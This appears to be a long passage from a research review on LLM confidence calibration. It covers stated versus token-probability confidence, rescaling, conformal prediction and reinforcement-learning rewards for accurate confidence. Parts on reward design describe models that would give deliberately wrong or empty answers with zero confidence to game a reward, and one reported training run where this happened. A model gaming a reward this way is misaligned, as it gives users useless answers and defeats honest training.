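Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models. On eight tasks with fixed options, they measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, stated and internal confidence had an average correlation of only 0.135, so either one explains less than 2% of the variation in the other.

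The correlation between the two measures was 0.48 when each was averaged within every combination of task, model and prompt. This fairly good agreement between averages is little help to a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

Instruction-tuned models stated higher confidence than base models and had a higher expected calibration error (0.287 compared with 0.191). Criticism, approval and unrelated text at the start of the prompt all raised the stated confidence and made it agree less with the token probabilities. Telling the model to base its number on its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

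One reason for the low correlation is that many models used only a few numbers. Smaller base models often gave an 8 or a 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, which left little room to distinguish between questions. Models that used more of the scale tended to have higher correlations, but their numbers were further from the token probabilities on average.

These results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues. Both studies found that token probabilities explain little of the stated confidence, but Kumaran and colleagues found another internal source for it, which Zhang and colleagues did not look for. A low correlation with token probabilities therefore doesn't show that a stated number is arbitrary. The effect of criticism and approval is more worrying, because neither is evidence about whether the answer is right. Since these remarks came before the question, they could have changed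 either the stored assessment or the way the model converted it into a number.

An answer's wording can also convey unjustified confidence when the user hasn't asked for a rating. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score how assertive a text sounds and applied it to explanations of whether political claims were true. The scores for GPT-4o's explanations agreed well with human readers' impressions but were only weakly related to GPT-4o's internal certainty. When that certainty was low, the explanations still sounded much too sure.

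### Interval estimates

Numerical estimates show the size of an approximation error as well as whether there is one. If a model's answer gives a product as between 30.4 and 30.6 million, the width of that interval indicates how large an error to expect. A set of intervals stated with 90% confidence is calibrated if 90% of them contain the true value.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small commercial models for intervals on 500 questions that call for a rough calculation, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Answers are given as exponents of ten, so 13 means $10^{13}$. Across the models, intervals stated with 99% confidence contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time.

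For GPT-4o-mini, Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from the token probabilities. They took the probability of each power of ten as the next token, collected the most probable ones until their total exceeded the requested confidence, and used the range from the smallest to the largest. These are the shares of intervals that contained the reference answer:

| Requested confidence | Stated interval | Interval from token probabilities |
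|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The stated intervals contain the true value about equally often, whatever confidence level the prompt specifies. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the 90% intervals would be about half as wide as they should be, and the 99% intervals about a third as wide. The model's intervals seem to stay about the same width even when the prompt specifies a higher confidence level.

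Epstein and colleagues propose that a model acts as if it could see only part of its own probability distribution, which they call a "perception tunnel". Suppose that part contains a share $\beta$ of the total probability, and the model gives an interval containing a share $1-\alpha$ of what it sees. If the full distribution is accurate, the interval contains the true value with probability

$$\beta(1-\alpha)$$

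With $\beta = 0.65$, this gives 58.5%, 62% and 64% for the three rows of the table. These values are close to the observed figures, but the ceiling could have other explanations.

A faulty answer key would not fully explain why the stated intervals missed so many reference answers, because the intervals from token probabilities contained the reference answer at least 85% of the time. The stated intervals therefore left out many values to which the model gave fairly high probability. At least one reference answer does appear to be wrong. The answer given for the question about pennies is $10^{13}$, but Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a US penny is 19 millimetres across, which gives about $4 \times 10^{14}$. If many reference answers were this far off, good intervals would miss them.

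Errors on these questions can come from missing knowledge, such as the size of a penny, or from approximate calculation, such as the division. The models were also small and from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to the best models of 2026.

### Report or imitation?

A stated confidence of 90% may report something about how the model processed the question, or the model may be imitating what people write after similar answers, as Xiong and colleagues suggest. They point to the round numbers and narrow range of the stated confidences, which resemble patterns in human writing. This is weak evidence of imitation, because a person with a real sense of how likely an answer is to be right also rounds it to 80% or 90%. The intervals that models state are better evidence, since their width hardly changes with the requested confidence even though the token probabilities contain a wider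 range of answers.

The stored assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found shows that the model doesn't make up the number as it states it, but this doesn't settle the question. A model could learn to recognise, as soon as an answer ends, that people would usually be sure of it. That judgement would also form at the line break and affect the rating when transplanted to another question.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that the stated confidence reflects the calculation that produced the answer. Changing the hidden state just before the answer, where the network chooses the answer's first token, had no effect on the stated confidence. The model seems to produce the number by rereading the finished answer. Because that answer was part of the prompt, the model would have given the same rating if someone else had written the same answer.

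Checking an answer a second time is useful for trivia, where a wrong name may fit the question badly. It is less useful for multiplication, because the same network has to approximate the product again, as it does with P(True).

The evidence best fits a combination of the two readings, in which an assessment of the answer influences how answers rank by confidence, while habits of wording and the prompt largely determine how high the stated confidence is. This would explain why asking ChatGPT for four guesses reduced its calibration error but hardly changed its ranking, and why GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could overestimate its chances by 50 points and still rank conjectures fairly well. It would also explain why praise and criticism can both raise stated confidence.

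Ranking alone doesn't prove that the model is really assessing its answers, because imitation can produce the same ranking. People are surer of easy sums than of hard ones, so a model that copied them would be too. A better test would use many products with the same number of digits and carries, about which people would write much the same thing. Within such a group, purely imitated confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.5. A clearly higher AUROC would mean that the stated confidence depends on how the network handled those particular digits. Comparing two equally accurate models would also help, because a model's number should predict its own mistakes better than the other's if the number reflects the model's own processing. Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage of this kind, but for a predictor trained on marked answers rather than for a number the model states when asked.

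## Can confidence be corrected after the fact?

If a model's confidence ranks its answers fairly well but the stated percentages are wrong, one can keep the ranking and replace the percentages. Someone asks the model a set of questions, grades the answers, and calculates how often those given with 90% confidence are correct. The model's answers stay the same and it needs no retraining, so this works even on a commercial model that only its developer can retrain.

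The same marked answers can also be used to train a second model to predict mistakes, or to determine how vague an answer must be to be likely enough to be true. All of these methods rely on later questions resembling the marked ones.

### Rescaling the numbers

Temperature scaling begins by turning a confidence $c$ into a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

$$z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

A logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 3 means 95%. The method divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, called the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability:

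$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

With a temperature of 2, a logit of 3 becomes 1.5 and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. A temperature above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it towards 0% or 100%.

The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise the log score on the marked answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is an easy problem with a single best solution, as long as the marked set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, the score keeps improving as $T$ approaches zero, and the method makes the model completely certain. This can easily happen with a small set of easy questions. Keeping $T$ at 1 or above guards against this by ensuring that the correction never raises confidence.

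Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. When each answer has a single logit for "correct" versus "incorrect", this keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. With several options, the ranking between questions can change. Suppose a model gives 60% to one option and 40% to the other on a two-option question, and on an eight-option question gives 65% to one option and 5% to each of the rest. At a temperature of 2, the 60% becomes 55% but the 65% becomes 34%, because the seven small probabilities all grow.

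*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular. For one network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, a single temperature reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters overfitted the marked examples and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues assumed that the marked examples and the later ones come from the same distribution.

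A temperature can't move a confidence across 50%. When GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own success on open conjectures, it chose only problems that it gave at least a 50% chance and solved 10.3% of them. Even an infinite temperature would only bring those forecasts down to 50%. Platt scaling removes this limit by adding a constant:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

For example, a slope $a$ of 1 and a constant $b$ of −2.6 would turn 60% into 10% and 80% into 23%. The ranking stays the same as long as the slope is positive.

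Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the right-or-wrong marks, without assuming a formula for the curve. It merges neighbouring confidence levels wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. Suppose a model is right on 50% of its answers at 60% confidence, 65% at 70% confidence and 55% at 80% confidence, with equal numbers of each. The method keeps 50% for the lowest level and gives the other two their average, 60%. It can fit any rising curve, but answers at merged levels end up with the same confidence.

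Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared the three corrections on the stated confidence of eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The questions were school science (ARC-Challenge) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), with 200 marked questions from each to fit the corrections. These are some of the calibration errors:

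| Model and questions | Accuracy | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, misconceptions | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.477 |
| Gemma3-1B, science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, misconceptions | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.581 |
| Gemma3-12B, science | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.509 |

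The top two rows show the 50% limit. These models nearly always stated high confidence but got only about a quarter of the questions right, so temperature scaling left an error of more than 25 points. Platt scaling lowered the error in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and question set. The exception, Qwen2.5-14B on science, already had a low error of 0.023, which rose to 0.033. Isotonic regression did about as well, but reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five.

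In the last row, Gemma3-12B's confidence on science questions was off by only 5 points on average after Platt scaling, but it was nearly useless for finding the wrong answers. This is close to the flat model that gave 70% to everything. Rescaling can't fix this, because it can't separate two answers that started with the same confidence.

Rescaling is of limited help when error is non-smooth. If a model gives 90% confidence to its answers for two nearly identical products and gets one wrong, rescaling assigns both answers the same new confidence. That confidence can be right on average, but it doesn't distinguish the wrong answer from the right one.

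The choice of raw number therefore matters. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) studied maths problems that models solve step by step. The tokens of the final answer often had probabilities close to 100% even when the answer was wrong, since a wrong answer can follow naturally from wrong working. Averaging over all the tokens of the solution gave a lower calibration error for every model and dataset. Isotonic regression then often worked with as few as 50 marked examples.

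### When the questions change

A correction fitted on one kind of question can be badly wrong for another. In Shen's tests, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on science and 8.94 on misconceptions. The science temperature turns a stated 90% into 91%, while the misconceptions temperature turns it into 56%. The model's stated confidence hardly varied with the task, so the correction had to account for the whole difference in accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that transfer between datasets and models was often asymmetric, so a correction fitted on one dataset may work on a second even if one fitted on the second fails on the first.

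*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a similar problem with a version of Mistral-7B trained on human preferences. Temperature scaling only partly removed the model's overconfidence on questions unlike those used to fit the temperature.

Sometimes one can adjust for the change without marking new answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes two situations in which this is possible:

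- Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the chance of a right answer to each question stays the same. One can then give more weight to the marked questions that have become more common. Suppose a model gets 98% of easy questions and 42% of hard ones right, and the new mix is one-fifth easy. Reweighting gives an overall accuracy of 53%. This requires marked examples of every kind of question that comes up later.
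- Under label shift, the share of right answers changes, but right answers still get the same spread of confidence as before, and so do wrong ones. The remedy is to shift every logit by the change in the overall log odds. If accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, a calibrated 90% becomes 79%.

Neither adjustment helps if the model has started making mistakes on questions it used to get right, which can happen after further training. Someone then has to mark new answers.

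### Predicting the error directly

Rescaling gives an easy sum and an obscure theorem the same correction if the model states 90% for both. A second model that reads the question could tell them apart. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, propose such a method, whose name stands for "direct epistemic uncertainty prediction". They run the main model on examples that it has not trained on, record its loss on each one, and train an error predictor $e(x)$ to estimate the loss from the input. They then subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the part that is due to chance:

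$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$$

For arithmetic, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Arithmetic involves no chance, so $a(x)$ is zero and the confidence is $1 - e(x)$.

The subtraction matters for weather. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the model outputs 0.8. Its expected squared error is 0.22, of which 0.21 comes from chance. The remaining 0.01 is $(0.8 - 0.7)^2$, the squared gap between $Q$ and $P^*$. In arithmetic the whole gap is approximation error, but in weather it also includes error due to limited data, so the method can't determine whether more computation or more records would help.

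Lahlou and colleagues objected to methods that measure uncertainty by disagreement, such as disagreement among networks trained on the same data. If all the networks fail in the same way, they agree and the uncertainty looks small. An error predictor can learn these shared failures because it trains on the actual mistakes.

Its own training data go out of date, however. A model may make a large error on an example, train on that example, and then get it right. Lahlou and colleagues deal with this non-stationary error in two steps. They record the loss on each new example just before the main model trains on it, so that the record shows how the model does on unfamiliar inputs. They also give the error predictor facts about the input's relation to the current training data:

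- whether the input is already in the training set;
- how densely the training examples cover that region;
- how much a set of plausible models disagrees about it.

With these "stationarizing features", the predictor can learn that errors are large where examples are scarce, which may remain true after the main model changes. In the paper's tests, the raw input alone was not enough, and adding it to the other features helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

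The experiments didn't use language models. The researchers trained one network to recognise ten kinds of object in photographs, then showed it photographs of house numbers. The predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the actual error, compared with 0.38 for the best alternative. Even the higher correlation leaves the order of the errors largely unexplained.

Irregular errors limit this approach more directly than they limit rescaling. The predictor has to generalise from marked questions to new ones, so its inputs must contain information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If they don't, it can at best learn the average error rate for that kind of question.

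### Training on marked answers

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained error predictors for language models. They collected about 20,000 graded answers from 16 existing question sets and used six open models based on LLaMA-2 and Mistral. The original model answers a question, then an adapted copy reads the question and answer and judges whether the answer is correct, "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is used as the confidence.

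They compared this with a probe, which reads the hidden states of an unchanged model. Adapting the network worked better, especially when the model had to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. The adaptation changes a small number of added parameters, and a penalty keeps the copy's language close to the original's. Adding the penalty reduced the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. About 1,000 marked answers were almost as useful as 20,000.

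The predictors worked well on some new kinds of question. Their results on social science were similar to those on other subjects, even though the training data contained almost none of it. A predictor trained on multiple-choice questions also worked on open-ended ones, though this transfer was harder than the reverse, and the probe largely failed at it. On questions with no known answer, the trained predictors gave lower confidence than an untrained model did.

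Programming was a harder test because the training data contained none. These are the results on 62 easy programming problems, where "before" means asking the model about its own solution without any training on marked answers:

| Model | Problems solved | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 41.0% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 70.2% | 21.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
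| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 13 | 52.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 70.2% |

The ranking improved for all three models, but calibration improved for only one. The individual figures are very uncertain because there were so few correct solutions, only two of them for LLaMA-2-7B. The pattern still makes sense, because the signs of a doubtful answer may carry over to a new subject, but the predictor has no marked examples to show how often the model succeeds there.

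Two further experiments suggest what the predictors learn. In one, Kapoor and colleagues kept each question and its mark but replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, so the predictor could learn only which questions tend to cause mistakes. This predictor did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. In the other, Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own.

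These predictors therefore seem to rely on the question and the finished answer, and to make little use of information specific to the computation behind it. That may be enough for trivia, but for four-digit products the second network would have to approximate the product itself to do better than the average for products of that size. The models date from 2023, and a stronger model might check answers better.

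### Sets that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set, and chooses the size of the set so that it contains the right answer with a given probability. The standard version, split conformal prediction, needs a score for how badly each possible answer fits, such as one minus the probability the model gives it. The steps for 90% coverage are:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers and compute the score of the right answer to each.
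2. Sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
3. For a new question, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.8, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. If a model gives 60% to 30,498,424, 30% to 30,498,324 and 10% to 30,488,424, the set includes the first two numbers.

In general, with $n$ marked questions and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and the guarantee is

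$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for the new question and $Y$ is its right answer. The proof needs only the assumption that the new question comes from the same source as the marked ones. The score of its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among all the scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, it can't exceed the 90th smallest marked score, and the right answer is in the set.

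This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate and its errors are not smooth, but a bad model produces a large set. If the model assigns the correct product a probability below 0.1% on more than a tenth of the questions, a 90% set may have to include hundreds of numbers.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Suppose 80% of the questions are easy and the sets contain the right answer 99% of the time, while on the hard 20% they contain it only 54% of the time. The overall coverage is

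$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.54 = 0.90$$

Out of 1,000 questions, 100 are misses, 8 on easy questions and 92 on hard ones. The guarantee is still satisfied, even though a user with a hard question has little more than an even chance that the set contains the answer. If the mix changes so that half the questions are hard, coverage falls to 76.5% and the guarantee no longer applies.

The probability is also an average over the different sets of questions that someone might have marked. With 99 marked questions, a particular cutoff's coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

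Shen uses a stricter kind of guarantee to decide when a model may answer without a human. A standard binomial formula, applied to the marked answers above a confidence threshold, gives an upper limit on the error rate that holds with 95% probability, even after allowing for the many thresholds tried. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified when the permitted error rate was 20%, and none did at 10%. Even Qwen2.5-14B, which answered 91.8% of the science questions correctly, failed at 10%, because 200 marked questions are too few to show that an error rate so close to 10% is below it.

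### Saying less

A long list of possible answers isn't much use to someone who asked a question in ordinary language. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme instead replace the answer with a less specific claim. They sample 100 answers from Llama3-8B and group those that mean the same thing. Starting from the most common answer, they add the groups closest to it in meaning to form larger and larger sets. GPT-4o then writes a claim for each set that should be true of the answers inside it and false of those outside.

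When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often answered Kiev, which is wrong. The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" is also wrong, but dropping "central or eastern" makes it right.

The remaining choice is what share of the samples a claim must cover. For each possible share, Jiang and colleagues test on marked questions whether the error rate could exceed the permitted limit, and they keep only the shares for which the data rule this out. They use this procedure because simpler conformal methods assume that a vaguer claim is never more likely to be wrong, which isn't always true of GPT-4o's claims. In a small manual check, 81% of the answers that fitted a claim were meant to fit, and 91% of the answers meant to fit did.

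On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, the share of true claims stayed close to the guaranteed minimum. The small model made true claims more often than GPT-4o by being less specific, but the claims also became steadily less informative.

Giving a less specific answer works well for some approximation errors. The three candidate products above are all just under 30.5 million, so "just under 30.5 million" is correct whichever of them is right, and it is often all the user needs. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a conjecture is true, because the only less specific answer is "I don't know". It also fails when a model applies the same wrong method every time. If all 100 samples give the same wrong number, they provide no range on which to base a less specific answer.

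Since the procedure takes a lot of computation, Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B to rewrite claims in one step, using examples from two sets of factual questions. Its rewrites of claims from biographies were true more often than the originals. But the guarantee doesn't cover biographies, because the marked questions came from elsewhere.

### Correcting by group and over time

If one correction doesn't fit every kind of question, one remedy is to fit several. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) sorts a model's code changes into clusters and applies Platt scaling locally. Replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or simple bins changed the ECE by only 0.01–0.02, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. The earlier multicalibration results for Qwen3-8B also suggest that correcting by group helps. Unlike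 a single rescaling, a correction by group can improve the ranking, because answers with the same raw confidence can receive different corrected confidences.

Conformal prediction allows the same repair. With separate cutoffs for easy and hard questions, each group gets its own 90% guarantee, and the sets for hard questions become larger. This requires more marking, because dividing 200 marked answers among ten groups leaves each group's accuracy uncertain by about 10 points. For a 99% conformal guarantee, any group with fewer than 99 marked questions needs a set that includes every possible answer. Someone also has to identify the groups in advance, which is difficult when the errors occur only with a rare pattern of carries that nobody has noticed.

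When marks keep arriving, the correction can also change over time. A simple online version of conformal prediction adjusts the miss rate $\alpha_t$ that it aims for after each question:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the next set larger. Because $\alpha_t$ can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, the average miss rate over $N$ questions must be within about $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma N)$ of the target. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and 1,000 questions, this bound is about 2 percentage points, and it holds even if the questions change or the developer retrains the model partway through.

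This is an average over time, so the misses can still be concentrated on the hard questions. It also depends on someone learning the right answer after each question. That is easy for multiplication, which a calculator can check. It is harder for a system that blocks actions it estimates to be dangerous, because nobody learns whether a blocked action would have done harm.

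## Can training make stated confidence accurate?

Rescaling adjusts a model's confidence after the model has stated it. Developers can also train the model to state a more accurate confidence itself, so that users see it in an ordinary reply. They can train the model on example answers with suitable confidences, or let it state its own confidence and reward it when that confidence is accurate.

### Learning from examples

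In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. They used about 10,000 examples, mostly additions and subtractions. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to GPT-3's average accuracy on questions with the same operation, number of digits and number format. If GPT-3 got 19% of some kind of question right, every example of that kind had a confidence of 19%, even where the answer was correct.

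The researchers then tested the model on two new kinds of question. One set covered multiplication, division and remainders. The other had questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3 found these much easier than the training questions, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21%. The calibration errors in this table come from bins with equal numbers of answers:

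| Source of confidence | Brier score, many right answers | Calibration error | Brier score, multiplication and division | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probabilities, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Same number every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The training transferred to only one of the two new kinds of question. On the questions with many right answers, the trained confidence was clearly the best of the three, although it was too low because the model had learned from harder questions. On multiplication and division, it did no better than a constant confidence and worse than the token probabilities.

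The labels also limited what the model could learn. Lin and colleagues point out that an average might give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. They chose this method because it was easy to run with OpenAI's tools, but they considered reinforcement learning more principled. In that approach, the model writes its own replies, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has to supply the right confidence for each answer, because the reward only requires knowing whether the answer is right.

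### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.01, which is more than the model gets for admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

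Vague answers also score poorly. If the question asks for someone's birthday, "sometime in autumn" gets no credit from a grader who expects a date, while "30 September" has a small chance of being right. Training on this reward therefore discourages the less specific answers that would be most honest when the model is unsure.

The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence that the model states. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model states 5% confidence or 100%, so nothing in the training corrects a model that habitually claims to be sure.

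Published tests also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who picks the model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

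$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs 1 point and an answer with a 60% chance earns 0.2 on average. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points and the same answer loses 3. A model that scores well has to know which side of the threshold it is on, but it doesn't have to say how sure it is.

### A reward for accurate confidence

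Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $c$ with every answer, and subtract its squared error from the reward for correctness:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0.

One might worry that the model will learn to give answers it knows are wrong, because it can then state a perfectly accurate confidence of zero. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. Its expected reward is

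$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term disappears when $c = p$, so the best report is the true probability, as with any proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the most likely answer is also the best one to give. If a model's candidates for 4,387 × 6,952 are 30,498,424, with a 60% chance of being correct, and 30,498,324, with a 30% chance, the expected reward is 0.36 for the first, 0.09 for the second, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

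Since the product is already settled, $p$ here means the share of correct answers among the cases that the model can't tell apart.

### Why the log score fails

The log score is also proper, so it might seem an equally good choice. The reward would be

$$R = y + y\ln c + (1-y)\ln(1-c)$$

and an honest report earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average. At $p = 0.6$ this is 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07. A knowingly wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so the model does better by writing nonsense than by giving its best answer.

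The table shows the expected reward for an honest answer under three versions of the reward. A negative value means that a deliberately wrong answer would earn more:

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
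| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The squared error and the log score both penalise uncertainty even when the stated confidence is honest. For an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, the expected reward for correctness is 0.5. The average squared-error penalty is 0.25, which is smaller than that reward, but the average log penalty is 0.69, which is larger. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, put the break-even point for the log version at about 65%. If the squared error is given double weight, its penalty also exceeds the expected reward when the chance of being correct is below 50%.

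A larger reward for correctness lowers the break-even point. No finite reward removes it, because the log penalty has no upper limit, but a large enough reward can make it too low to matter. If correctness counts about 5.3 times as much as the log score, a deliberately wrong answer earns more only when the honest answer has less than about a 1.3% chance of being right.

### What the training achieved

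Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers often left out one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence in the answer. In a separate run, they trained the same model on 15,000 maths problems.

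The last three columns of this table are averages over question sets that the model did not train on, six for the HotpotQA run and five for the maths run:

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new sets | ECE, new sets | AUROC, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
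| HotpotQA | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Maths | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On the trained tasks, adding confidence to the reward lowered accuracy by less than one point and greatly reduced the calibration error. The models trained with the ordinary reward gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90–100%, and their AUROCs were about 0.5, so their stated confidence was useless for finding mistakes.

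The improvement carried over to new question sets, where the calibration error was about half that of the model trained with the ordinary reward. But an average gap of 21–25 points is still large, and the error varied a lot between question sets. The model trained with the ordinary reward looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, but only because its accuracy happened to be about 90%.

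The confidence reward seems to matter more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the correctness-trained model wrote an analysis before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The size of the gain over the ordinary reward depends on the model. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

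### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with the log score by having the model answer first, then using the reward to train only how it states its confidence in that answer. The model therefore can't gain anything by answering badly on purpose. The method keeps the stated confidence between slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%, because the log of zero is undefined.

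They trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions and also tested it on everyday and medical multiple-choice questions, without further training:

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (trained) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| Everyday (new) | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |
| Medical (new) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |

Accuracy on trivia stayed at 63%. A probe on the hidden states was about as well calibrated on trivia, with an ECE of 0.019, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.817. On the new questions, the ranking improved both times, but calibration improved only on the medical ones. The correctness predictors that Kapoor and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern on programming problems.

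If a reward for confidence alone applies to the whole reply, including the answer, the model can score as well with an answer that is certain to be wrong as with one that is certain to be right. With the squared error, the expected reward for an honest report is $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, and this is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues tried this, and accuracy fell to zero as the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they limited the training to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy held up and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

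That AUROC is much lower than the one Bani-Harouni and colleagues got on trivia, but the questions and models were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Damani and colleagues suspect that the model they started with was a poor choice, because it had already been trained on correctness alone and may have lost some of its variety.

### Do models exploit a bad reward?

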